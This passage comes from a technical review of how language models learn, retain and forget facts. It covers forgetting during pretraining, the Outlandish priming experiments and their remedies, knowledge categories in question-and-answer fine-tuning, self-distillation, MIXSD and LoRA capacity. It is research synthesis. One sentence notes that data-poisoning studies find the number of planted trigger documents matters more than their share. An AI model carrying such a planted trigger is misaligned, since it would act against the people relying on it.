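
| Updates since the exposure | Share of peak left, as measured | Share implied by the earlier line |
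|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 68% | 72% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 39% | 41% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 19% | 15% |

The match is surprisingly good for two experiments with different models, texts and learning rates, and it may be partly luck. The match fails for the earliest documents. According to the line, about 3% of their trace should remain after some 22,000 updates, but the model kept 21%. The last updates used very small learning rates, so they presumably erased little.

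The number of steps is therefore a poor predictor of forgetting. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), a study of a model that finds web pages by generating their identifiers, instead adds up the learning rates of all the steps since the last exposure. A training pair stayed among the model's top ten answers until this sum reached about 0.29. The model had half forgotten the pair by 0.42 and completely forgotten it above 0.56. At a constant learning rate of 0.0001, a sum of 0.42 takes 4,200 steps. The model retained pairs best if it saw them late in training, while the learning rate was still high enough for it to learn them. It learned almost nothing from exposures at the very end, when the rate was a fifth of its peak or less.

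That model trained without weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, so its forgetting must have come from updates for other data. This supports the interference account. Where developers use weight decay, it probably adds to the forgetting. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that both other data and weight decay pushed the Pythia models toward forgetting heavily repeated sequences. The models seem to have retained these sequences because the sequences kept recurring in the training data.

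Banaei and colleagues also found that the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 per token for one copy of an arXiv paper to 0.73 for 32. The second figure means that an average token is about twice as probable as it would otherwise be.

Two of their side results help show whether a model learns content or style. ArXiv papers that were never in the training data gained 0.042 per token, nearly twice the 0.023 from training on a particular paper. The researchers can't fully separate the larger gain from hardware differences between the runs, but it suggests that the model mostly learned what arXiv papers are like, and learned less about what any one of them contained. When they inserted a paper's LaTeX source and tested the model on text extracted from the PDF, only about 35% of the effect carried over, with wide uncertainty.

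### Can a model recite something it saw once?

A 2% rise per token falls far short of recall. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested recitation directly in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They put a new 256-token text into a single batch, trained Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for another 200 steps, and prompted them with pieces of the text. At a batch size of 128, the larger model correctly continued the text for at most about 12 tokens, and it reached this peak some 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. Larger batches, which dilute the text more, gave shorter continuations. When the researchers shuffled the tokens of a text beforehand, the models correctly continued it for about five tokens.

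Earlier work had found models reciting sequences that seemed to occur only once or a few times in their training data. Huang and colleagues checked such cases by hand and concluded that most or all only appeared to be memorized from so few exposures. Over half were filled-in templates, and others were slight variants of common text or predictable patterns such as number sequences. In some cases the model could produce the sequence before training on it.

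The evidence conflicts on whether a longer-trained model picks up new text more easily. Huang and colleagues found that later Pythia checkpoints recited longer stretches after the same number of exposures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, found the reverse with invented passages from Chang and colleagues' dataset. They trained OLMo checkpoints further on biomedical abstracts and inserted the passages ten times. Later checkpoints gained less from the passages and lost more accuracy on six general benchmarks. The result held across several learning rates and when ordinary web text replaced the abstracts.

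A later checkpoint already predicts ordinary prose well, so it needs a smaller gain in log-probability to recite a whole sentence correctly, which may explain some of the disagreement. But it doesn't explain why Kim and colleagues found a decline and Chang and colleagues found no change, since both measured log-probability. Kim and colleagues attribute the decline to later checkpoints relying on fewer of the vectors stored in their MLP layers, so new facts keep overwriting the same ones. When they artificially boosted the less active vectors in a final checkpoint, it learned more and forgot less, though it still did worse than a mid-training checkpoint.

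### The share of the data

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested how corpus size dilutes inserted text, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters pretrained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The researchers inserted the same book passages, invented biographies and test questions into both corpora, choosing at random whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised a text less well when the same number of copies was spread through the larger corpus. Sixteen copies are about 6 billion tokens apart in the small corpus and 31 billion apart in the large one, so the model goes through five times as much training between exposures, during which it can forget the text.

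In the large corpus, a simple test based on the loss barely distinguished biographies inserted once from unseen ones. It ranked the inserted biography higher 54% of the time for the larger model and 51% for the smaller, where guessing gives 50%. With 16 copies, the figures were 90% and 70%. The number of copies needed to memorise a text also depends on the measure. For Wikipedia passages in the small corpus, the larger model's loss was clearly lower after 4 copies, but the model only began to recite passages exactly at 16.

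Timing mattered as much as quantity. Wei and colleagues trained additional 1-billion-parameter models, inserting the texts during only one quarter of pretraining. A model given the texts in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of pretraining, while one given them in the last quarter showed more memorisation than a model given the same texts throughout.

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) estimated how large a share of the training data a fact needs before a model can answer questions about it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 210 billion tokens, including many rewordings of four of Chang and colleagues' passages. Every 1,000 steps, a program checked the probability of the correct answers and raised or lowered the number of insertions to keep that probability on a rising target line. The final model answered 25% of the questions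 correctly. Each passage took up about 0.003% of the training data, or more than 6 million tokens. If a passage is around 500 tokens long, each one appeared, in some wording, roughly 13,000 times.

This is probably far more than the minimum. The program kept the model's knowledge of the facts rising slowly from the start of training, so most of the insertions went to offset forgetting. Inserting the facts in a burst late in training should take far fewer insertions, judging by the Hubble timing results.

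A model may also learn almost nothing from a factual dataset that makes up too small a share of its training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed a dense factual dataset with web text and found a sharp threshold, which depends on model size by a power law. The proposed explanation is that training allocates a model's limited capacity to whatever reduces the loss most, and facts that rarely appear reduce it too little. Two remedies follow from this explanation: dropping some facts at random, so that the rest appear more often, or restating the facts more compactly. Planted trigger phrases may be an exception, since some data-poisoning studies find that the number of documents matters more than their share.

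### From one trace to a fine-tuning run

When a company fine-tunes a model on its thirty pages, by contrast, the 10,000 tokens fill about five sequences of the length OLMo uses. A batch of eight could hold the entire dataset, so the model would train on every fact at every step, with no gap between exposures in which to forget and little or no other text to dilute the update. The pretraining experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much a model can learn this way. They are more useful for predicting what happens if the company later trains the model on something else.

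A new fact fades only if training continues, because a model's weights stay fixed once training stops. Even substantial later training can leave most of the effect intact. Banaei and colleagues put their models through the full sequence that turns OLMo 2 1B into a chat assistant, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average effect of a single exposure survived. However, a document's effect before this stage was only weakly correlated with its effect afterwards (0.32), so a strong effect from a particular document was not guaranteed to last.

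Many passes over a small dataset can also make a model lose facts it has just learned, which experiments with ten exposures scattered among other text can't show. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA for 100 passes over a set of documents about particular entities. The model got steadily better at predicting the training text until the improvement levelled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

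## Single surprising texts: how one passage spills into unrelated answers

Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied priming by training models on one text at a time, then checking whether a word from the text appeared where it didn't belong. One text, a fanciful passage about hurricanes, linked the color vermilion with joy. After training on it, the model described sand, human skin and polluted water as vermilion.

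### The Outlandish dataset

The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 1,320 short texts, a dataset they named Outlandish. Each text ends with one of 12 keywords: three colours (mauve, purple, vermilion), three places (Canada, Guatemala, Tajikistan), three jobs (electrician, nutritionist, teacher) and three foods (haggis, ramen, spaghetti). Everything before the keyword is its context, and the researchers can measure the probability a model assigns to the keyword after that context.

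Every keyword has 110 texts, ten at each of 11 grades of strangeness. The tamest are long and short statements of true facts, followed by boring stories and rambling ones. The middle grades are, in order, reports of invented discoveries, stories crowded with characters, a friend's tall tales, fantasies, and stories set in faraway lands. The strangest are encyclopedia articles that contradict known facts, and fantasies with their words in random order. Researchers can therefore compare how far "haggis" spreads after a dull text and after an absurd one.

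Sun and colleagues inserted each text into a separate training run, either fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, or continued pretraining on Wikipedia. The text replaced one of the eight items in the minibatch for 20 consecutive steps on Alpaca or 40 on Wikipedia. Covering the whole dataset once took 1,320 runs. The models were two sizes of PaLM 2, Gemma 2B, Llama 7B and FLAN, an instruction-tuned model with the same architecture as PaLM 2.

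### Measuring memorisation and priming

Let x be the keyword, C the text before it, and T a test prompt on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". The memorisation score compares the keyword's probability in its own text before and after training:

S_mem = P_after(x | C) / P_before(x | C).

The priming score makes the same comparison for the test prompts and averages the ratios:

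S_prime = mean over T of [P_after(x | T) / P_before(x | T)].

Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" after the prompt about sand from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100. If the probability of "brown" falls only from 0.6 to 0.59, a model that always gives its most probable answer will still answer "brown". A model that samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities will answer "vermilion" about once in 100 tries, up from once in 10,000.

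The average can also be misleading. If the ratio is 100 for sand, 2 for polluted water and 1 for skin, the priming score is about 34, even though two of the three probabilities hardly changed. Prompts where the keyword was very unlikely to begin with can dominate the score.

In the experiments, the effect reached the models' answers. When Sun and colleagues sampled ten tokens after each prompt, the keyword appeared more often when priming scores were higher. One sampled answer described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". In some cases the keyword even overtook an answer the model had previously favoured with high certainty, as when vermilion replaced grey as the colour of sand.

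Priming was much weaker, though still present, when the prompts were about a different theme. A model trained on the vermilion text was far less likely to mention vermilion when asked about countries or jobs.

### Predicting priming before training

Sun and colleagues took eight measurements of each text before training, including its length, its readability, the model's loss on the whole text and the probability of the keyword in its context. The keyword's probability correlated most consistently with priming. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, while more probable keywords caused very little. The pattern held for all 12 keywords, both training tasks and all the models.

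The threshold comes from scatter plots, so it is best treated as a rough guide. The relationship is unlikely to be an artefact of using ratios. For all 110 texts for a keyword, training starts from the same model and testing uses the same prompts, so the probabilities in the denominator of the priming score are identical. Differences in priming between two texts for "vermilion" must therefore come from training.

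An ordinary text can contain a surprising keyword. One of the boring stories ends "I heard someone say the artist was from Tajikistan", and few readers would have guessed the country. Many facts that a company might want to teach a model are also ordinary but hard to guess. For example, a lowest safe operating temperature of −17 °C is unremarkable, but the model may have given that figure a very low probability.

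A word that is hard to guess may differ in an important way from one that contradicts what the model expects. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that probability alone can't separate these cases. They add entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The model's prediction probably has high entropy for the country in the boring story, but it has low entropy for the colour of a ripe banana, because the model is confident that it is yellow. In their experiments on maths data, leaving out the loss on tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy nearly eliminated the damage to general benchmarks. Sun and colleagues tested the keyword's entropy and probability as separate predictors and measured priming, not benchmark scores, so the two sets of results are compatible. The results suggest that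 two equally improbable keywords might have different side effects.

### How little exposure it takes

Twenty consecutive exposures is a lot, so Sun and colleagues also spread them out. They inserted a text once every K steps of Alpaca fine-tuning, and the relationship between keyword probability and priming persisted with K up to 50. With K at 20, three presentations were enough to show it, even though the inserted text made up only one in every 160 training items.

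The researchers also trained PaLM 2 on two texts from different themes at once. Each text caused about as much priming as it did alone. This is weak evidence about training on a company's thirty pages, because those pages contain many new facts on closely related subjects.

They tested the models when training on the text ended, so the results don't show how long priming lasts. If priming behaves like the log-probability gains from passages inserted during pretraining, later training on other text would gradually weaken it.

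### The missing mechanism

Learning a surprising word seems likely to cause more disruption, because the model's prediction has to move further. One can measure this distance in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is roughly how far the keyword's score exceeds the scores of other words. Raising a keyword's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 takes a change of 4.4. Raising it from 0.00001 to 0.9 takes 13.7, about three times as much.

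However, the surprising word doesn't get a much stronger push at any one step. The push on its score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability, as *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) also notes. That gives 0.9 for a keyword at one in ten and 0.999 for one at one in a thousand. The main difference is how long the push stays strong. Neither calculation produces a threshold at one in a thousand, because the required change grows smoothly as the starting probability falls.

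If surprising keywords caused more priming because their probability had further to rise, memorisation and priming should increase together during training. Sun and colleagues checked this over the first five gradient steps on each text. In PaLM 2, texts with larger gains in memorisation also had larger gains in priming. Gemma and Llama showed no such link, although keyword probability predicted priming in those models too. FLAN also differed significantly from PaLM 2, and since the two share an architecture, the explanation must involve how the models were trained. Sun and colleagues say they do not yet know the mechanism.

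Kaplan and colleagues tested interference between overlapping keys as an explanation for forgetting. It would also explain why priming stays mostly within a theme, since prompts about colour, for example, presumably have similar internal representations. It doesn't obviously explain why surprising keywords spread further in models where memorisation and priming are unrelated. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) proves a related result for a simplified one-layer model, in which gradient descent links facts to implications that occur alongside them, whether or not one causes the other. The same tendency would lead a model to draw both valid and false inferences from new facts.

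Priming seems to depend on changing the weights. Sun and colleagues placed each text in PaLM 2's prompt instead of training on it, introduced it as a strange but true story, invited the model to draw strange consequences, and then added the usual test prompts. Even with this encouragement, the relationship between keyword probability and priming was much weaker than after training, although it was still visible for some keywords, such as "electrician". This gives a company worried about odd side effects another reason to put the manual in the prompt.

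### Rewriting the text with stepping stones

If a surprising keyword causes priming, making it less surprising should reduce the effect. Sun and colleagues tested this by rewriting the texts so that a related word prepares the model for the keyword. The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the keyword's probability in the original text and select texts where it is very low.
2. Have Gemini rewrite the text with the same facts but more explanation, using a closely related word before the keyword.
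3. Train on the rewritten text.
4. Test for priming as before, and check memorisation using the original text.

One original text stated that "the primary color of a ripe banana is vermilion". The rewritten version described the banana as "a bright red-orange color, more accurately described as vermilion". After "red-orange", "vermilion" is much easier to predict.

The researchers applied this to the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorised the original keyword. Because these texts were the worst cases, some of the fall might have occurred with any new version of them. But rewording the text and shuffling its sentences reduced priming less, as did training on consequences of the claim, which suggests that this doesn't explain the whole fall.

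This is the best evidence that low probability causes priming rather than merely accompanying it. But the rewriting moves some of the surprise to another word. A model that assigns a high probability to a ripe banana being yellow should also assign a low one to "red-orange". The priming score tracks only "vermilion", so it would not show whether the model had begun to describe sand as red-orange. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the measure to synonyms and related terms, which would show how much of the improvement is real.

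Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, found a similar benefit using a broader measure of damage. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct with LoRA on Python programming problems. Training on the original solutions lowered the model's scores on other tasks by an average of 35%. When they instead trained it on solutions it had first reworded in its own style, which made them much more predictable, those scores fell by only 5%. However, its score on new programming problems was then 10% lower than before fine-tuning, compared with 2% lower after training on the original solutions.

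Wu and colleagues got an even better result by keeping the original solutions and leaving the surprising tokens out of the loss. Scores on other tasks then hardly changed, and the programming score rose by 3%. They left out tokens with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), which were roughly a fifth to a quarter of the total.

That approach is better suited to teaching a skill, as in a programming course, than to teaching new facts, as in a product manual. In the sentence about Zorvathine, "cooled" is both the surprising token and the fact, so leaving it out of the loss would protect the model's other abilities by keeping the model from learning the fact. Diao and colleagues' method, which gives less weight to tokens where the model is confident, has the same drawback for facts that contradict the model's expectations. Stepping-stone rewriting at least keeps the fact in the training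 data.

### Discarding the largest updates

Sun and colleagues found their other remedy by accident. Earlier work on merging models had shown that keeping only the largest 10% of the weight changes from fine-tuning can preserve performance on a task. When Sun and colleagues kept only the largest 15% in PaLM 2, the model retained both memorisation and priming. When they instead kept the next-largest 15%, priming fell. This led them to discard the largest changes and keep the rest.

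The method works as follows:

1. Save the weights before training on the text.
2. Train for 20 steps, then subtract the saved weights from the new ones to get the change in every weight.
3. Within each group of weights, set the largest 8% of the changes to zero.
4. Add the remaining changes to the saved weights.

In symbols,

ω_new = ω_old + m ⊙ Δω,

where Δω holds the changes, m is 0 for the largest 8% and 1 for the others, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Discarding 4% had only a mild effect. Discarding 8% left memorisation largely intact and did not harm PaLM 2's ability to predict Wikipedia text. This table gives the reductions in priming for both remedies.

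| Remedy | PaLM 2 | Gemma 2B | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepping-stone rewriting | 75% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Discarding the largest 8% of changes | 96% | about 70% | about 50% |

A cut in priming can look more selective than it is, because a thoroughly learned keyword can stay probable in its own text even when the whole update is weakened. For example, training might raise the probability of "vermilion" from 0.0001 to 0.99 in the training text, and from 0.0001 to 0.01 after an unrelated prompt. If the whole update were shrunk by 15%, and the changes in log-odds shrank in proportion, the probability would fall only to 0.93 in the training text but to 0.005 after the unrelated prompt, which would halve the priming score. So in Llama, discarding the largest parts of the update may have done little more than weaken it overall.

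The result for PaLM 2 is harder to explain this way. In the same example, cutting priming by 96% would require shrinking the update by 70%, and the keyword's probability in its own text would then fall below 1%. Since PaLM 2 still memorised the text, its largest changes probably contributed much more to priming than to memorisation. A simple test would be to shrink the whole update evenly and compare the results.

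A possible reason is the common shift that Palit and colleagues largely reversed by removing the strongest direction from each weight update. Training on a single keyword might similarly push the model towards "vermilion" whenever it has to name a colour, with no other new answers to cancel the push. But the largest individual weight changes don't necessarily lie along the strongest direction, and Palit and colleagues did not test priming. Their edit also lowered recall of the new facts, whereas Sun and colleagues report little loss of memorisation.

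"Memorisation" here means only that the model still predicts "vermilion" at the end of the original text, which is close to word-for-word completion. A model could pass this test and still be unable to answer a reworded question about which colour goes with joy. The test also doesn't show whether the model would treat the claim as true, and studies of implanted beliefs find that this too depends on the claim's prior plausibility. A company that wants customers to get correct answers would need to test either remedy on reworded questions before calling it harmless.

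### Spillover that keywords don't reveal

Sun and colleagues ran the Outlandish experiments on models from 2023 and early 2024, and nobody seems to have directly replicated them on newer models. In the closest follow-up, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues measured wrong answers instead of keyword probabilities. They first taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about a group of invented people. They then fine-tuned it on reasoning questions about a new group of invented people and tested it on questions about the first group.

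To find out why the damage spreads from one question to another, they wrote variants that separated the effect of wording from that of meaning. The figures below compare the model with one fine-tuned on the same kind of question about familiar people.

| Test question, compared with the training question | Share of tokens in common | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | 100% | 25.6% |
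| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Wording mattered far more than meaning, which makes the limits of priming in the Outlandish experiments harder to interpret. The vermilion text ends with "the color vermilion", and the test prompts begin with "The color of", so priming that seems to follow the theme of colour might partly follow the word "color".

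Dang and colleagues also offer a partial explanation. Training on unfamiliar people reduced the model's attention to the name in the question, so the name had less influence on the answer. Penalising changes to the attention layers' outputs substantially reduced the errors, which suggests that the shift in attention was probably part of the cause. Ending the training with a small batch of facts the model already knew also reduced the errors substantially. The equivalent for priming would be a model that gives too little attention to "sand" and too much to "the color of", but nobody seems to have tested this on Outlandish.

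Training on false answers can also make a model less truthful in general. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) examines models trained on false answers to suppress particular facts. These models made up answers markedly more often on unrelated tasks. A search for one keyword, such as "vermilion", would miss this effect, because a model could give a false answer about sand without using that word.

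Some traces of training don't appear in the model's answers. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models' internal activity on the first few tokens of random web text, before and after training on a narrow topic. In a model trained on documents with false claims about baking cakes, the average difference decoded to words such as "Culinary", even though the web text was unrelated to baking. Adding the difference back into the model at greater strength made it include recipes in unrelated replies. These models were trained on many documents about one subject, so a single text may leave fainter traces. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but in some cases the model then learned the intended material less well. In the Outlandish experiments, priming occurred even though seven of the eight items in every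 batch were ordinary text.

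## Question-and-answer fine-tuning: new facts learned, old facts lost

The Outlandish experiments trained models on one or two texts at a time, so they can't show how many facts a model gains or loses from a dataset. Researchers usually count these facts with short question-and-answer pairs, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Paris". Each pair holds one fact, so they can test thousands of facts separately before and after fine-tuning.

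### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

Any set of real questions mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called SLiCK to tell them apart. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question many times, starting each prompt with a few solved examples chosen at random. They recorded the model's most probable answers and some randomly sampled ones, then used these to sort the facts into four categories.

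| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer is right with every prompt | 46.6% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer is right with some prompts | 32.4% |
| WeaklyKnown | Most probable answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | 5.3% |
| Unknown | No right answer of either kind | 15.8% |

The shares come from Kaplan and colleagues, who put 3,530 questions to Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They chose four kinds of fact that the model knew unusually well, such as which country a place is in. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) used a similar scheme on 21,036 questions from an online knowledge base. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not know 68% of the answers under that scheme, although a fact classed as unknown may still have left a trace in the weights.

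### What learning new facts costs

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a PaLM 2 model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them it began to get other questions wrong. A straight line fitted the test accuracy well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U (in %),

where K is the number of known facts the model has learned so far, as a share of the training set, and U is the same for unknown facts. Learning a set made up entirely of unknown facts would thus cost about 8 points, roughly what learning a set of known facts would gain. Because the unknown facts come late, stopping early avoids most of the damage, along with most of the new facts.

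Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a cleaner test of the cause. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and held out other HighlyKnown facts of the same kinds for testing. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy reached nearly 100% on the known training facts and 93% on the held-out ones. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and accuracy on the held-out facts fell by about 15 points, to 78%. The fall stopped once the model had finished learning. A model trained only on known facts ended at 96%, so the new facts caused the drop. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B lost 11 to 12 points in the same way.

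Training on known facts alone did harm one group, the WeaklyKnown facts. Accuracy on them dropped from about 15–17% to 4–5%, but stayed near 14% with the mixed training set. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on firmly known facts teaches the model a way of answering that makes weakly known ones harder to recall. The group was small, and the model rarely got these facts right to begin with.

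A company that stops fine-tuning after one or two passes through the data will find that its model has learned the format but few of the facts. This may help explain why so many practitioners believe that fine-tuning teaches form, not facts. With more passes, Kaplan and colleagues' model recalled 95% of the 8,000 unknown facts. It was tested on the same questions it was trained on, so the figure measures recall, not flexible use.

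### Learning the format without the facts

Researchers can also deliberately teach a model the form without the facts. Kaplan and colleagues repeated the training while freezing different parts of the model. They also trained the input matrices and the output matrix of the MLP (feed-forward) layers separately.

| Weights trained | New facts recalled | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
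|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| MLP output matrices only | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| MLP input matrices only | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| All MLP matrices | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

The model already had the answers to the known training facts, so its performance on them mostly tests whether it has learned how to respond. The unknown facts also require it to learn new answers. When only its attention layers were trained, the model did well on the known facts but almost completely failed on the unknown ones, so a model can learn to answer questions in the right format without storing the facts in the training answers.

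The result also narrows down what causes forgetting. One might have thought that a model loses old facts because fine-tuning turns it from a general text predictor into a machine for short answers. But the attention-only model made that change and kept nearly all its old facts. Down the first four rows, accuracy on held-out facts falls as the number of new facts rises. (One passage in the paper's appendix reports that training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting, which conflicts with these measurements.)

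Attention layers may still be able to hold facts. Tan and colleagues stored random sequences in adapters on attention layers, though less efficiently than in adapters on MLP layers. Attention-only training might therefore pick up more facts at a higher learning rate or over many more passes. It looks like a good default for a company that wants only a house style, but it would defeat the purpose of fine-tuning for one that wants customers to get the right operating temperature.

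### Keeping the old predictions

Self-distillation is meant for that second company. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then trained on known and unknown facts together with the loss

L = L_task + λ L_distill,

L_distill = τ² × average over tokens of Σ_y q_y log(q_y / p_y).

L_task is the ordinary next-token loss. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities p have moved from the teacher's probabilities q and is zero when the two agree. The weight λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes this divergence. The temperature τ divides the scores before they become probabilities, and values below 1 shift the teacher's probabilities further toward its most likely tokens.

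It may seem odd that this works, because the teacher doesn't know the new facts and the two halves of the loss pull in different directions. A small calculation helps. For an answer a that is a single token, and with τ = 1, the combined loss is lowest when

p_y = (1[y = a] + λ q_y) / (1 + λ),

where 1[y = a] is 1 for the new answer and 0 for every other. Suppose the teacher gives Greece a probability of 10% for the invented town of Bergadena, and Italy 30%. With λ = 1, the model settles at 55% for Greece and 15% for Italy. It will answer "Greece", and the other countries keep their old order at half strength. Ordinary fine-tuning would go on pushing Greece towards 100% and everything else towards zero. In the associative-memory account of interference, that extra pushing is what spills over onto Milan, so it makes sense that stopping it protects old facts.

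Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5. Accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model recalled 93.4% of the new facts, compared with 94.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. Smaller values of λ protected old facts less. At λ = 1.5, the model took much longer to learn the new facts. This fits the formula, because the new answer is then guaranteed only 40% of the probability, and an old answer to which the teacher gave a high probability can remain more likely.

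Results also depended on when the teacher copy was taken. A copy taken before any fine-tuning gave the worst results, presumably because it made it harder for the model to learn the format. Copies taken after more than one pass were also worse than a copy taken after one, since by then the teacher had started to drift.

The method also worked on messier data. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where facts come up only incidentally. With ordinary fine-tuning, factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its best level during training, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for training the attention layers alone. A judge model chose the self-distilled model's replies about as often as the ordinary model's, while the attention-only model did slightly worse. The tests used only 229 facts and 200 instructions, so the gap between the two remedies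 may well be noise.

### Mixing two versions of the same model

*MIXSD* (2026) takes a similar idea further by rewriting the training answers. Two versions of the original model generate the new answers together. The "expert" has the question and the correct answer in its prompt, while the "naive" version has only the question. Each token comes from the expert with probability 1 − λ and from the naive version with probability λ, and both then continue from the text so far. The model trains on the resulting answers with the ordinary loss.

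The aim is to avoid the damage from learning improbable tokens, as with the programming solutions that a model first reworded in its own style. Most of these tokens come from the wording, which the model can replace with its own. The researchers taught three Qwen3 models facts about invented people, places and organisations, then averaged their scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

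| Model | Benchmarks before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After *MIXSD*, λ = 0.5 | New facts recalled (ordinary / *MIXSD*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 56.5 | 14.3 | 40.3 | 99% / 97% |
| 4B | 82.6 | 43.2 | 77.5 | 100% / 89% |
| 8B | 72.2 | 46.1 | 72.4 | 100% / 97% |

The benefit from wording alone depends on the model. With λ = 0, every token comes from the expert, so the training answer is just the fact in the model's own words. The 4B model still scored 76.4, almost as high as with mixing, but the 1.7B model fell to 8.6, lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

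For a one-token answer, mixing has the same target as Kaplan and colleagues' loss. If the expert always gives the right answer, training on the mixture at λ = 0.5 moves the model towards an even average of the new answer and its old prediction. The method should break down at λ = 0.7, where the target may give the right answer a probability of only 30%, and a wrong answer to which the model previously gave more than about 43% can beat it. Recall of the new facts fell at that setting, to 71% in the smallest model and 73% in the largest.

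Some losses don't show in the averages, such as the 4B model's fall from 77.6 to 59.9 on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, with λ = 0.5. The benchmarks also measure something different from Kaplan and colleagues' held-out facts, because a model used to giving short answers may do badly at mathematics without having forgotten any mathematics. *InstructReplay*, which studies this harm to general behaviour, cites earlier work attributing much apparent forgetting to a change in how the model responds.

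### Penalties on the weights

Keeping the weights close to their old values seems a more direct way to preserve old facts than keeping the outputs close to theirs. Kaplan and colleagues tried several ways of constraining the weights on their 16,000 questions, each at its best setting. One of these, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight matters for old knowledge and penalises changes to the important weights most.

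| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from a saved copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Stronger penalties protected old facts better, but mostly by preventing the model from learning new ones. With a strong elastic weight consolidation penalty, held-out accuracy rose to 86.9%, but recall of new facts fell to 44.4%. Elastic weight consolidation was at a disadvantage here because it normally needs the data for the old task, and only a model's developer has its pretraining data. The researchers used known facts instead.

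The gap plausibly arises because a penalty on distance treats nearly all directions in weight space alike, while only some of them change the model's answers about real cities. With self-distillation, learning city-like names moved the model's internal representations of real places only about as far as learning random identifiers did, which supports this explanation. *MIXSD* similarly reports that the size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well than a measure that counts changes in sensitive directions more heavily.

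### How many facts fit in a small adapter

In the table above, LoRA helped only a little. Pletenev and colleagues tested it at the lowest possible rank, 1, on the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained separate adapters on sets of 1 to 3,000 unknown facts, with ten passes over each set. Adapters trained on up to 500 facts learned essentially all of them, and the adapter trained on 3,000 learned 98%.

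The adapter probably had enough space for the new facts, since at 2 bits per trainable parameter it could hold around 70,000 facts of 50 bits each. To see what else had changed, the researchers re-sorted all 21,036 facts after training and counted those that had moved to a lower category, for example from always right to sometimes right. They also tried adding HighlyKnown facts to the training data, which people often recommend as protection against forgetting.

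| New facts | No known facts added | One per new fact | Ten per new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.4% | 11.8% |
| 10 | 24.5% | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| 100 | 17.2% | 15.1% | 18.1% |
| 500 | 19.5% | 19.1% | 21.3% |
| 3,000 | 23.5% | 20.2% | 14.9% |

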